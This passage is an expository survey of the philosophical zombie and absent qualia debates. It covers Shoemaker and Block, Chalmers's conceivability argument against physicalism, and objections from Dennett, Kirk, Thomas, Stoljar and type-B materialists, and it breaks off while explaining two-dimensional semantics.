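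Many physicalists had meanwhile given up the identity theory for a different reason. It seems that a creature with no C-fibres, perhaps with different chemistry, could still be in pain. Functionalists allow for this by defining a mental state by its causal role, much as we define a mousetrap by what it does rather than what it is made of. On this view, pain is roughly the state that results from injury, makes a person want to be rid of it and leads her to protect the injured part. In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor suggested that a state might play this whole role without feeling like anything. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia, so this became known as the absent qualia objection.

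Kripke's reasoning applies to functionalism too, as *Materialism and Qualia* explains with an example of Block's. Suppose the population of China organised itself so that its members together played the causal role of pain. If it is even possible that the nation would not be in pain, pain isn't the same thing as playing that role.

Sydney Shoemaker replied that absent qualia are impossible. His argument also threatens zombies, because a physical duplicate of a person has states that play all the same causal roles as hers. It runs as follows:

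1. Pain normally leads a person to believe that she is in a state that feels a certain way.
2. Any state that played the whole causal role of pain would lead her to the same belief, and to the same cries and complaints.
3. If such a state could lack any feel, then the feel of pain makes no difference to what people believe or do.
4. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference of this kind.
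5. So if such a state could lack any feel, nobody could know that pain feels like anything.
6. But people do know that pain feels like something.
7. So a state that plays the whole causal role of pain cannot lack a feel.

Shoemaker asks what right each of us would have, if absent qualia were possible, to deny that our own pains lack any feel. Looking inward wouldn't help, since it would produce the same belief either way. A brain scan wouldn't help either, though it might show that a man lacks some brain state the rest of us have when we are in pain. That would be evidence that he feels nothing only if we already knew that our own brain state comes with a feel, and we have no better evidence for that than he has that his does.

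Step 4 relies on a causal theory of knowledge, on which we know about things only through their effects. Shoemaker denied relying on the cruder doctrine that a claim is meaningless unless someone can check it. He argued that when ordinary people talk about how they feel, they are talking about something they can know. He also allowed that red things might look to one person as green things look to another without any difference in their behaviour. He thought this made sense because a person whose own colour experiences switched overnight would notice.

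In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) accepted that we know how our pains feel and did not dispute a causal theory of knowledge. He attacked step 3. He imagined a body that looks human from outside but has a little man in its hollow head. Nerves from the eyes and ears light up lamps. The man looks up the pattern in an enormous table, writes the number of the next state on a blackboard, and presses buttons that move the muscles. The table describes a particular person, so the body does whatever she would do, such as asking for aspirin when she would have a headache. But the little man needn't have a headache, and it is hard to see why the whole system should have one. Block calls the state that plays the role of pain in such a body "ersatz pain".

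Block used this story to show that the feel of our own pain may have effects even if ersatz pain is possible. He did not expect it to convince anyone that ersatz pain is possible. A computer that works by moving fluid through pipes could have an exact functional counterpart that works by electricity, but nobody would infer from this that the fluid does nothing in the first computer. In the same way, the feel of pain may do a job in us that the little man's table and buttons do in the hollow head. Someone who believes in absent qualia doesn't have to share Shoemaker's treatment of the feel as something like the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer, which could have been different without affecting anything.

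This is a good reply. If the feel of the woman's headache helped to cause her belief that her head hurts, she can know about it even under the causal theory. The hollow-headed body would say the same thing for a different reason, but that doesn't undermine her knowledge, just as a stranger's hallucination of a hot cup doesn't undermine her knowledge that the cup in her hand is hot. So Shoemaker did not show that a functional duplicate must have experience. Block did not show that it could lack experience either, but he only needed to rebut an argument that it couldn't. Shoemaker defended his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981), and agreed with Block that if absent qualia are possible, functionalism fails as a general theory of mind.

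Block's reply helps someone who believes in zombies much less. The hollow head has a table and buttons where the woman has neurons, so something else can do the job that the feel does in her. Her zombie twin has the same neurons, and nothing physical replaces the missing feel. If causal closure holds and her experience is non-physical, then the feel really is like the colour of the wires, and step 3 is hard to deny. A defender of zombies who accepts causal closure would have to reject step 4 to escape Shoemaker's conclusion, and explain how people can know about their experiences without being affected by them.

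Russellian monists have another way out, because the intrinsic nature they credit with producing experience may also do the causal work physicists describe. A zombie's matter could then have a different intrinsic nature that does the same work, as electricity does the work of the fluid.

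## Chalmers's zombie argument of 1996

Campbell and Kirk had based their case for zombies largely on intuition. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers tried to strengthen the case with five arguments that nobody could work out the facts about experience from the physical facts by reasoning alone. He then argued that this is enough to refute physicalism.

### P and not-Q

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, gives a more exact version of the argument than the one in the book. Let P be all the microphysical truths put together, a complete description of every fundamental physical thing in the language of physics. Let Q be some truth about experience, such as "someone is conscious" or "the woman with the coffee is tasting something bitter". The statement "P and not-Q" then means that everything physical is just as it actually is, but Q is false. The argument runs:

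1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not-Q is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If P and not-Q is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

When Q is "someone is conscious", P and not-Q describes a zombie world.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Premises 1 and 2 imply that P and not-Q is possible, and premise 3 then implies that physicalism is false. A physicalist therefore has to reject at least one premise.

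Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition of physicalism, on which any possible world physically identical to ours contains everything ours does. Q is true in our world, so a physically identical world where Q is false would lack something ours contains. This assumes that Q is true, which illusionists may deny. Q must also be a positive truth, because physicalists can accept worlds that are physically identical to ours but also contain angels. Alternatively, P can include a "that's all" clause, stating that the world contains nothing beyond what P requires.

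The wording of the 1996 argument confused some readers. Chalmers moved directly from the claim that a physically identical world without experience is "logically possible" to the claim that experience is something over and above the physical. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, his 1999 reply to critics, he explains that by "logically possible" he meant roughly "conceivable". Those readers had taken him to mean "metaphysically possible", so they looked for the controversial step in the wrong place. The later version of the argument makes that step, from conceivability to metaphysical possibility, a separate premise.

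In the same reply, he divided physicalists, whom he calls materialists, by the premise they reject. Type-A materialists deny premise 1. They think the facts about experience follow from P by reasoning alone, so a zombie is really no more conceivable than a married bachelor. Chalmers aimed his five arguments at them. Type-B materialists accept premise 1 but deny premise 2. Most of them compare experience to water, which is necessarily H2O even though people could only learn this through investigation. Chalmers thought type-B materialism was perhaps the most popular view of consciousness at the time, and he answered it with a theory of meaning called two-dimensional semantics.

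### One altered experience is enough

The argument needs only a small difference in experience, not a zombie's complete lack of it. Let Q be the truth that the woman, at noon, sees a certain shade of grey in the corner of her eye. Physicalism is the claim that the physical facts fix every positive fact, including Q. It is therefore false if there could have been a physically identical world in which she saw a slightly darker grey for that one moment.

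This matters because many people object to zombies in particular. They find it absurd, for instance, that a creature with no experience should write books about experience. Chalmers points out that such objections don't apply to a woman whose experience differs from her duplicate's by one shade of grey. But the woman and her duplicate would describe the grey in the same words, for the same physical reasons, so one can still ask how either of them knows which shade she sees.

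The possibility of altered experiences supports a weaker conclusion than the possibility of zombies. If altered experiences are possible but zombies are not, the physical facts could explain why people have experiences at all, but not why red things look the way they do. Shoemaker's position was close to this, since he denied that zombies are conceivable but accepted that colours could be inverted. Chalmers replied that inverted colours were enough for his argument.

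### Five reasons to accept premise 1

Chalmers finds it obvious that zombies are conceivable, and admits that this is partly a brute intuition. But he thinks that anyone who says the idea contains a contradiction should show where it is. He gives the example of a mile-high unicycle. If someone insisted that it was contradictory, we could do little except repeat the description and wait for an explanation. This is reasonable, but experience is harder to understand than a unicycle, so the idea of a zombie could contain a contradiction we haven't noticed, and he needs more than the intuition to rule that out.

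Chalmers's first argument adapts a thought experiment of Block's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, tiny people disable someone's brain and take over its work, each doing the job of one neuron and using a phone to receive and send signals. The rest of the body carries on as before. (In the book, the people are the population of China and they use radio links.) Chalmers suspects that this system would feel something, but he only needs the question to be open, because then we can conceive of the system feeling nothing. If neurons that send the same signals then replace the tiny people, it is hard to see why the absence of experience should become inconceivable. If it remains conceivable, a zombie is conceivable too.

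The tiny people help because we are used to finding experience and living brains together, which may make an unconscious brain sound contradictory when it is only unfamiliar. They also help answer the complaint that nobody can really imagine billions of neurons. Chalmers replies that the detail could matter only because of what it enables the brain to do, and the tiny people do all of that. However, a functionalist who thinks that being in pain just means having a state with the right causal role will say that the system is in pain by definition, because the tiny people play that role.

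In the second argument, which concerns inverted colours, the woman has a physically identical twin who sees blue where she sees red, and red where she sees blue. The twin calls fire engines "red", as everyone does, but they look to the twin as the sky looks to the woman. Some philosophers object that colours are not interchangeable. Red seems warm and blue seems cool, and people can distinguish more shades of red than of yellow, so after a swap the twin's reactions would not match the twin's experiences. Chalmers answers that this would be odd but not contradictory. He adds that there could be creatures who saw only two colours, with no such differences between them. Strictly, that example applies only to those creatures, but it would be surprising if brains determined how colours look to us and not to them. This argument can persuade people who accept that a physical duplicate must have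 some kind of experience.

The third argument concerns what someone could learn from physics alone. Suppose an observer who had never had an experience knew everything about the physics of the universe. The observer could work out which things were alive and how their economies worked, and would discover that many organisms claimed to have experiences. Chalmers thinks the observer would naturally conclude that no experience lay behind these claims. We know otherwise only because each of us has experiences, which is why there is a problem of knowing whether others have minds but no similar problem about their economies.

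If experience followed from the physical facts, the observer could have deduced it. But nobody can check what such an observer could deduce. Our own uncertainty about whether a mouse feels pain is weaker evidence, since it might only show that we don't know enough about mice. The example is also awkward for Chalmers, because the observer can explain everything people say about their experiences without believing that they have any.

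For his fourth argument, Chalmers borrows Mary, a character from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She is a leading neuroscientist and knows all the physical facts about colour vision, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn a new fact. If that fact had followed from the physical facts by reasoning alone, she could have worked it out in her room.

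Jackson took this to show directly that physicalism is false. Many of his critics answered that Mary only learns an old fact in a new way, much as someone might know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H2O. That answer may save physicalism, but critics who give it accept premise 1, since they allow that Mary couldn't have deduced what she learns. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow concede less, holding that she gains an ability, such as recognising red things, but learns no fact. Chalmers replies that she plainly discovers something about what the world is like, though this mostly restates the intuition. Still, he is probably right that the Mary argument is more effective than the zombie argument against type-A materialists, because it is much harder to deny that Mary learns something than to deny that zombies are conceivable.

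The fifth argument suggests why the others lead to the conclusions they do. To deduce that something is alive from facts about its molecules, a biologist needs some idea of what being alive means. Roughly, it means being able to reproduce, adapt and metabolise, so once she has explained how an organism does these things, she has explained its life. Chalmers argues that no such analysis works for experience. He thinks that defining a conscious state as one that a person can report, or that guides her behaviour, changes the subject. He compares it to defining "world peace" as "a ham sandwich", which would make world peace easier to achieve. Physics describes how things are arranged and how they change. Chalmers argues that we can deduce only further facts about arrangement and change from this description, and that experience is more than that.

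A vitalist might once have argued the same way about life. Chalmers responds that vitalists mainly doubted whether physical mechanisms could do everything that living things do, and their doubts faded as biologists found the mechanisms. He thinks that explaining everything the brain does would still leave experience unexplained.

Chalmers later said that the zombie argument may rest on this fifth argument rather than the other way round. He acknowledges that the five arguments overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. If a functional analysis of experience is correct, the tiny people are conscious by definition, and the all-knowing observer could find out who is in pain. Chalmers says that disputes about whether there is anything left to explain often end in table-pounding. In his informal surveys, people took his side by two or three to one. They could all be mistaken, but a functionalist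 would still have to explain why her analysis seems so wrong to them.

### First impressions and ideal reasoning

Even if zombies seem conceivable to nearly everyone, premise 1 could still be false. Chalmers distinguishes two senses of "conceivable". A hypothesis is conceivable at first sight to a person who can't rule it out by reasoning when she first considers it. It is ideally conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. A flying pig is almost certainly conceivable in both senses, and 2 + 2 = 5 in neither. In difficult mathematics, a hypothesis can be conceivable in the first sense but not the second. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, a mathematician could suppose that it was false without noticing any contradiction. Its falsehood was conceivable at first sight, but never ideally conceivable or possible.

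Premise 2 is therefore false if "conceivable" means conceivable at first sight. The argument needs ideal conceivability, which makes premise 1 harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the less we require for a situation to count as conceivable, the easier it is to accept premise 1 and the harder it is to accept premise 2.

Some critics think zombies are conceivable only at first sight. Bailey argues that creatures who don't reason perfectly can't know what perfect reasoning would show, and so can't know whether zombies are ideally conceivable. Chalmers replies that we can sometimes know what perfect reasoning would show. For example, we know that even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out whether there is a table in this room without looking.

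That is a fair answer to Bailey's general claim, but the table is an easy case. We understand why reasoning alone can't settle whether the room has a table, because neither possibility is contradictory. To be equally confident about zombies, we would need to understand why no amount of reasoning could get from P to experience. The fifth argument is meant to explain this. Chalmers says that physics, including any likely future physics, describes only structure and change, so a perfect reasoner could deduce experience only if it were definable in those terms. Premise 1 is about as secure as that argument.

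### Blockers

Premise 3 is the least controversial, but some philosophers have questioned it too. Physicalists already allow that a world could share our physics and contain something extra, such as angels, and they accommodate this by restricting physicalism to positive facts. *Blocking Definitions of Materialism* (Hawthorne, 2002) discusses a more troublesome addition, a non-physical spirit that, without moving a single atom, prevents anyone from feeling pain. Philosophers call such things blockers. The restriction doesn't help here, because people's pains are positive facts and the blocker removes them.

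According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leuenberger suggested in 2008 that physicalists could appeal to blockers, which would prevent brains from giving rise to experience. They could say that our world is wholly physical and that brains give rise to experience in it because there are no blockers. Zombies would be possible only in worlds with blockers, so their possibility would not refute physicalism.

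The encyclopedia replies that most physicalists can't accept this proposal. If the woman's pain is a pattern of firing in her brain, or if that pattern constitutes it, then no possible world has the pattern without the pain. A blocker could no more separate them than it could remove the water from a glass and leave the H2O. The proposal therefore suits only someone who thinks that brain states give rise to experiences in some looser way, and it is unclear whether that view is still physicalism.

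Another reply is to include the "that's all" clause in P, which rules out blockers. A defender of Leuenberger's proposal would then have to show that zombies are conceivable, or possible, only when something blocks their experience. But a world with our physics, no experience and nothing else seems just as easy to conceive as one with blockers.

### What could replace physicalism

If the argument succeeds, several views of experience remain possible. Chalmers proposed that fundamental laws link physical processes to experience, in addition to the laws of physics. He compared this to the nineteenth century, when physicists failed to explain electricity and magnetism in mechanical terms and had to accept electric charge as a basic feature of the world.

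This view leads towards epiphenomenalism if causal closure holds. If all experience were removed from our world and the physics left as it is, every physical event that had a cause would still have a sufficient one. The same physical causes operate in the actual world, so the woman's pain seems to do nothing to move her hand. Chalmers does not call himself an epiphenomenalist, because he thinks causation is too poorly understood to settle the matter, but he accepts that we can explain all behaviour without mentioning experience. This sounds wrong in the case of the hand, but he doesn't consider that a serious problem, since we regularly see the movement follow the pain and would naturally infer a causal link. He is more worried by what it implies about our judgments that we are conscious.

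John Perry objected that the zombie argument assumes epiphenomenalism. If pain helps to move the woman's hand, he thought, we should not be able to conceive of the hand moving in the same way without it. Chalmers points out that many type-B materialists find zombies conceivable and also think that experience has effects. Even an interactionist can accept that zombies are possible. She thinks that pain makes certain neurons fire, so in her zombie world the same neurons fire at the same moments, either for no reason or because something else makes them fire. Her zombie world, unlike the usual one, is not causally closed, because she thinks our world isn't either. It would be bizarre, but it would still have our physics without our experience, so it counts against physicalism just as much.

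In 1996, Chalmers was less sympathetic to interactionism than he later became. Eccles had suggested that the mind influences quantum events in the brain. According to quantum mechanics those events are random, so Eccles's theory implies that physicists would find a pattern in them. In principle, one could test this by simulating a brain with truly random events and seeing whether its behaviour got worse, but Chalmers thought it very unlikely that it would. He also had a more general objection, which he applied to Eccles's view that the non-physical mind consists of units called psychons. We could describe how psychons affect neurons without mentioning that they feel anything, so it seems we could imagine them having the same effects with no experience. An interactionist might answer that feeling is the nature of a psychon, so without feeling there would be nothing to affect the neurons.

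Russellian monists say something similar about ordinary matter. P describes mass only by what it does, and in another world a different property might do the same things. Suppose the intrinsic nature of our matter gives rise to experience. When we conceive of a zombie, we may then be conceiving of something with a person's physical structure but a different intrinsic nature. Anything that matched the person in both respects would be conscious. Chalmers's final conclusion is therefore that "materialism is false or Russellian monism is true". Whether Russellian monism is a kind of physicalism depends on whether we count these intrinsic natures as physical, and he expects many physicalists would reject it anyway.

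In 1996, Chalmers was most attracted to this way of giving experience a causal role, because the intrinsic nature of matter would do the causing. But this view requires that either very simple things, such as electrons, have some experience, or their intrinsic natures are not experiences but somehow combine to produce them in a brain. He found it hard to imagine how the second option would work.

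## Attempts to show that zombies are inconceivable, 1995 to 2008

Chalmers said that anyone who finds a contradiction in the idea of a zombie should show where it is. Several philosophers have tried, one a year before his book came out. Some argue that people who think they have imagined a zombie have imagined something else. Others look for the contradiction in what zombies would say about experience, or in what the idea of a zombie implies about us.

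### Zimboes

In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate how much they have to imagine. He was responding partly to Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, who had written that zombies would be very unlikely to develop words for mental states. But zombies by definition behave exactly as we do, so they would be as likely as people to start talking about beliefs and pains. Another easy mistake, which Dennett says he tested on his students, is to think that a zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove but not be upset by the memory.

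That would be true only of a simple zombie. Dennett calls a zombie a "zimbo" if it also has beliefs about its own beliefs and other inner states, or at least states that function like such beliefs. Suppose an interviewer asks the woman with the coffee how it tastes, and then what it was like to answer that question. To give the same replies, her zombie twin has to keep track of its own states, so it must be a zimbo. It will think it is conscious, and it may wonder why pain has to hurt.

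Dennett then explains pain by describing what happens in a zimbo. In a simple animal, damage sets off an alarm and the animal pulls away. In a creature like us, other aims can override the alarm, and the conflict between them produces complaints, memories, plans for revenge and thoughts about how awful it is. Dennett thinks that once we have explained these effects, no separate feeling is left to explain. Someone who claims to remove experience in imagination while keeping all these abilities is, he says, like someone who claims to remove a person's health while every part of the body still works perfectly, because neither experience nor health is an extra part that could be taken away.

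Dennett is right that people often imagine zombies as duller than they would be, and anyone who finds zombies conceivable for that reason should reconsider. But Chalmers's zombies do everything that zimboes do, and he still sees no contradiction. Dennett needs a reason to think that a zimbo must have experience. The comparison with health provides one only if experience, like health, consists in things working in a certain way. That is functionalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that assuming functionalism in an argument against zombies begs the question. *Could Daniel Dennett be a zombie?*, a reaction to Dennett's later book *Sweet Dreams* (2005), makes a similar complaint. On its reading, Dennett thinks consciousness is only what behavioural and objective tests can detect, so nothing that passes them could count as unconscious.

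Dennett thought the burden of proof lay with his opponents. He challenged them to describe a difference between conscious people and zombies that isn't just the difference between zimboes and simpler zombies. He was convinced that belief in zombies would die out overnight if philosophers imagined them properly, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. The obvious answer is that the woman tastes the coffee and her twin doesn't. Her twin would give the same answer about itself, which is a problem for her but doesn't make the description of the twin contradictory.

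### Imagining an absence

In 2004, Eric Marcus gave a different reason for thinking that people only seem to imagine zombies, which Woodling (2014) quotes at length in *Imagining Zombies*. We can imagine Abraham Lincoln from outside, by picturing his body, or from inside, by imagining how the world looked and felt to him. A zombie Lincoln is no different from outside, so Marcus thinks we have to imagine the difference from inside. But imagining anything from inside means imagining some experience. We can picture an empty room by picturing the room around the emptiness, but an absence of experience has no such background. Marcus concludes that people who think they have imagined a zombie world have pictured the bodies and merely left the experiences out, which isn't the same as imagining that there are no experiences.

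Torin Alter replied in 2007 that Marcus was relying on too strict a rule, that to imagine the absence of something we must imagine something else that guarantees its absence. Woodling thinks Marcus was relying on a different rule, that we can imagine someone having or lacking experiences only by imagining the situation from the inside, but he considers this too strict as well. When he imagines his brother skydiving for the first time, he imagines that the jump feels like something to his brother, even though he pictures it from the outside and doesn't imagine the feeling itself.

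Marcus could answer that an absence of experience is harder to imagine. Woodling also considers a version of the story in which his brother passes out just before the jump and feels nothing. Fainting explains the absence of experience in that case, but nothing physical could explain it in a zombie. Even so, most people can conceive of a universe in which life never began and nobody ever felt anything. They don't conceive of it from the inside, so Marcus's rule implies that they can't conceive of it at all. The zombie argument also doesn't require a mental picture, only that reasoning alone cannot rule zombies out.

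Hanrahan, in *The Problem With Zombies* (2008), asks how anyone could recognise a zombie. She describes a traveller who visits other worlds to look for zombies and finds someone eating a chocolate truffle with every sign of pleasure. The best explanation is that the person is enjoying the taste, so the traveller could never justifiably conclude that she had found a zombie. To do so, she would have to stop treating behaviour as evidence of experience, and then she would have no reason to think that other people in her own world were conscious either. Hanrahan infers that we can't conceive of a zombie world.

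A reader of *The Problem of Zombie Minds*, a blog post with a similar argument, objected that the question is whether a zombie world is possible, not whether anyone could know that its inhabitants were zombies. We describe possible worlds without having to visit them and gather evidence. Someone who believes zombies are possible also doesn't have to doubt that her neighbours are conscious, because she can think, as Chalmers does, that our laws of nature rule zombies out.

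### "I love that smell"

Thomas (1996), in *Zombie Killer*, examines what zombies say about experience. Suppose a woman smells roasting coffee beans and says "I love that smell", and her zombie twin says the same. The woman is talking about an experience, but the twin has none. Thomas argues that every account of the twin's remark has consequences that defenders of zombies should find unacceptable.

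To lie so consistently, the twin would need mental machinery that the woman doesn't have, and then it wouldn't be her duplicate. It would also have to know when to lie. Someone could tell it about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, using only ordinary words such as "see", "red" and "know". The twin uses those words truthfully on other occasions, so it would have no cue that the conversation had turned to experience.

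Alternatively, the twin might be honestly mistaken. Thomas objects that a mistake normally means that someone's thinking has gone wrong, whereas the twin thinks exactly as well as the woman does. He adds that if zombies can be mistaken about being conscious, we can't rule out that we are mistaken too.

The twin might also be saying nothing meaningful. But a statement containing a word that refers to nothing is usually false rather than meaningless, as in Thomas's example, "I have a jabberwock in my pocket". And if the twin says "I believe I have experiences", that seems to be a true report of its belief. Avoiding these problems would require treating everything the twin says as meaningless, even its directions to the station. Thomas thinks the philosopher John Searle, who closely connects meaning with consciousness, could consistently accept this. Most people would find it hard to believe,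 since the twin's words suit each situation as well as the woman's do.

Thomas also considers whether the twin might be telling the truth in a language whose words have slightly different meanings. This reading might work for "belief", because the twin has states that do the job of beliefs. It is hard to see how it could work for the felt qualities of experience, since a zombie is supposed to have no counterpart to them.

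A defender of zombies does best to say that the twin is mistaken. Thomas's first objection to this is weak, because good reasoning can lead to a false belief, as when someone takes a perfect wax apple for a real one. His second objection is more serious, because the woman reaches her phenomenal judgment by the same physical steps as the twin. This raises a doubt about whether she can know that she is conscious, but a twin that wrongly takes itself to be conscious could still be conceivable.

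### Kirk's argument from contact with experience

After turning against his own argument of 1974, Kirk tried to find an actual contradiction in the idea of a zombie. He set out his argument in a book, *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005), and more briefly in *Zapping the Zombies* (2006) and *The inconceivability of zombies* (2008). Shoemaker had asked how we could know about the feel of our pains if it had no effects. Kirk asks how we could even think about it. His argument can be put as follows:

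1. If zombies are conceivable, then it is also conceivable that people consist only of working bodies and non-physical experiences, where the bodies cause the experiences and the experiences have no physical effects.
2. Such people could attend to their experiences, compare them and remember them.
3. Attending, comparing and remembering involve processes in which one change causes another.
4. Experiences with no physical effects cannot take part in these processes, so the body must carry them out alone.
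5. A bodily process is not about an experience merely because the body causes that experience and the two match in structure.
6. Nothing else could connect these people's bodily processes with their experiences.
7. So such people could not attend to their experiences, compare them or remember them.
8. Steps 2 and 7 contradict each other, so people of this kind are not conceivable, and neither are zombies.

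Kirk's argument for step 1 starts with a zombie world and adds whatever non-physical thing makes the difference between us and zombies. Physical causes already account for everything the bodies do, so nothing physical is left for the addition to cause. Kirk thinks anyone who can conceive of zombies should also be able to conceive of the resulting world, even if she believes that experience affects the body in our own.

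Step 2 reflects something we take for granted about ourselves. Kirk gives the example of preferring the taste of one wine to another and buying a second bottle of it. An epiphenomenalist can say that the taste only seems to cause the purchase, because brain processes cause both the taste and the purchase. But she can't treat our ability to attend to tastes as a similar illusion, because she couldn't have a theory of experiences if nobody could think about them.

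Most of the argument's force comes from step 5, which Kirk supports with an analogy. He imagines that he has a zombie twin called Zob. A change in the laws of nature in Zob's world then causes the visual processes in Zob's brain to produce moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match those processes so closely that if Kirk could see them, they would look to him like an accurate record of Kirk's own visual experience. But Zob never notices the pictures, and his thoughts aren't about them. Now suppose that Zob's brain instead produces experiences that have no effects. Kirk asks why Zob should be any better able to think about those. Being non-physical doesn't make them easier to think about, and in one respect they are harder to reach than the pictures, which Zob could at least see by looking at the soles of his feet.

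Hauser (2006), in a review also called *Zombies and Consciousness*, found the argument convincing. It would also rule out Chalmers's inverted colours, because the woman and her inverted twin would differ only in something that had no physical effects.

The analogy has a weakness, because Zob would have to look at his feet to find out about the pictures, while a person doesn't have to look at her pain to know that she is in pain. Kirk could agree and reply that people of the kind described in step 1 can't account for this. *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide* (Sepetyi 2021) explains that whether the zombie idea itself is to blame depends on what its defenders think about experience and thought.

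Epiphenomenalists who think that the brain does all our thinking have the most difficulty, since they believe that we are people of this kind. They have to deny step 5 or step 6. Howard Robinson suggests denying step 5 on the grounds that a thought might be about an experience because the same brain event caused both. Similarly, falling air pressure can cause both tomorrow's rain and a forecaster's belief that it will rain, and her belief is about the rain even though the rain didn't cause it. But she can think about rain because rain has affected her or people she has learned from, whereas epiphenomenalists hold that experience has never affected anyone's brain. Chalmers instead denies step 6, because he thinks that acquaintance, a direct relation to one's own experience, connects us with it without any causal link.

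Other defenders of zombies think that attending and remembering are themselves non-physical. They can deny step 4, because experiences might affect a non-physical mind even if they had no effect on the body. Kirk objects that the body already causes every experience, so one experience contributes nothing to causing another. Sepetyi replies that this follows only if the body causes each experience directly and on its own. The body might instead cause a pain, which then causes a non-physical thought about it. Kirk could respond that causal links are never logically guaranteed, so it should be conceivable that experiences affect nothing, not even thoughts. Sepetyi answers that people with such experiences could not think about them, so step 2 would be false.

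An interactionist can deny step 2 even if she thinks the brain does all our thinking. In her view, we can attend to the taste of wine because the taste affects our brains. If someone added tastes that don't affect brains to a zombie world, its people would taste the wine and say everything we say about it, but none of their thoughts would be about the taste. Sepetyi compares this to hallucinating a table when a real one happens to be in the same place. Even if the hallucination is just like seeing the table, it isn't a perception of that table.

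It is strange to suppose that someone could have a taste in her mouth and be unable to think about it, and by 2008 Kirk was relying on this. He held that contact with an experience is part of having it, so he denied that interactionism offers an escape. But Sepetyi points out that the claim about contact can be used against step 6. If contact comes with an experience as angles come with the sides of a polygon, nothing further has to connect them. He adds that this reply is available only to people who think that our awareness of our present experiences is non-physical, and that it can't explain memory, since today's memory of yesterday's toothache has to be an effect of the toothache.

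Sepetyi's replies work for people who hold that experience affects the brain, or that at least some thinking is non-physical. They don't help the epiphenomenalist who assigns all thinking to the brain. Sepetyi reads *The Conscious Mind* as seeming to assume that thinking is physical in this way, although Chalmers rejected that assumption a year later. Kirk's argument is therefore better evidence against one theory of experience than against the idea of a zombie. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's dispute with Chalmers, which began in 2008, turned on a related objection to experiences without effects.)

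An interactionist could even grant that zombies are inconceivable, because nothing purely physical could do all that people do. This would not help physicalists because, as Bailey argued in 2009, if causal closure is false then so is physicalism, and if closure is true then zombies are possible and physicalism is still false. The second half of this argument still depends on the claim that Kirk set out to refute.

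### Physical facts we may not know

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Stoljar argues that the zombie argument assumes we know all the relevant physical facts, when we probably don't. This objection doesn't depend on finding a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. P includes every physical truth, known or unknown. Someone who has read half of a detective novel may find nothing that rules out the butler's innocence, but the second half may prove him guilty. In the same way, P and not-Q may seem free of contradiction only because we don't know the part of P that rules out not-Q. On this view, a physicalist can believe that the physical facts guarantee experience without being able to say how.

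If "conceivable" means that even perfect reasoning could not rule something out, our ignorance doesn't make premise 1 false, but it does give us a reason to doubt that we know it is true, which weakens the argument. Chalmers answers that any likely future physics will also describe only structure and change, so filling in the missing facts wouldn't help. Stoljar therefore needs missing facts of another kind, and in 2001 he suggested that they might concern the intrinsic properties of physical things. That brings his position close to Russellian monism, which Chalmers's conclusion already allows.

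## Whether what is conceivable is possible, 1997 to 2010

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable (premise 1 of the zombie argument) but deny that this makes them possible (premise 2). In their view, zombies are like water that isn't H2O, which is conceivable but impossible.

Suppose the woman's pain when she touches the hot cup is a pattern of firing in her brain, pattern B. Her twin's brain would contain the same pattern, so the twin would be in pain and wouldn't be a zombie. But nobody could discover that pain is pattern B by thinking about what "pain" means. Scientists would have to find that pain and pattern B always occur together, and that pattern B is enough to make the hand move. If pain makes the hand move too, the simplest conclusion is that pain is pattern B.

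Brian Loar defended a view of this kind in a 1990 paper, revised in 1997, and Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin did so in a 1999 response to Chalmers. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hill and McLaughlin deny that something must be possible just because it is conceivable in principle. They say that if sensations are brain states, then it is an a posteriori fact that any physical duplicate of our world has the same sensations.

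The physicalist is only defending her position here, though she may seem to assume the identity that the zombie argument is supposed to refute. She needs to show that our ability to conceive of zombies leaves open whether pain is pattern B, but she doesn't have to prove that it is. She still has to explain why zombies seem possible, because Kripke had argued that the usual explanation, which works for heat, fails for pain.

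### Why zombies might seem possible

Hill and McLaughlin's explanation is psychological. When a neurologist thinks about pattern B, she thinks about cells and electrical signals, but when she thinks about pain, she may remember or imagine how it feels. They argue that these are separate abilities, so she can easily combine the thought of pattern B with the thought of no pain. The two would seem separable, they say, "even if they were necessarily one". They add that our intuitions about zombies have significantly different psychological causes from many other intuitions about what is possible, so we could distrust our intuitions about zombies and still trust the others.

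Chalmers replies that we also use different abilities to think about colours and shapes. That may explain why we can conceive of a red square, but nobody infers that red squares are impossible. Hill and McLaughlin could answer that we have seen red squares, so we don't need to rely on conceiving of them to know they are possible. This answer doesn't work for another of his examples, silicon-based life, which nobody has seen but most people would still call possible.

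He thinks an explanation of the kind Kripke gave for heat has to show both why people can conceive of something and how it can still be impossible. In his view, Hill and McLaughlin have done only the first, which is easier. Their claim about how things would seem if pain and the brain state were the same thing doesn't do the second. He compares it to saying that 1 + 1 would seem to be 2 even if it were 3, which gives us no reason to doubt arithmetic.

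Hill and McLaughlin's account still has some force against anyone who relies only on the feeling that zombies are possible, since we might well have that feeling whether or not they are. Chalmers instead bases his case for premise 2 on two-dimensional semantics, a general theory of how words apply to possible worlds.

### Two ways to describe a world

The sentence "water is not H2O" can be true or false of a world whose lakes hold XYZ instead of H2O, depending on how we consider that world.

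We can suppose that the XYZ-world is our own, so that chemists have made a mistake and the liquid in our lakes has always been XYZ. In that case we should say that water is XYZ, so "water is not H2O" is true. Or we can accept that our lakes hold H2O and treat the XYZ-world as a way things might have been. We should then say that the XYZ-world has no water, only a liquid that resembles water, so "water is not H2O" is false there.

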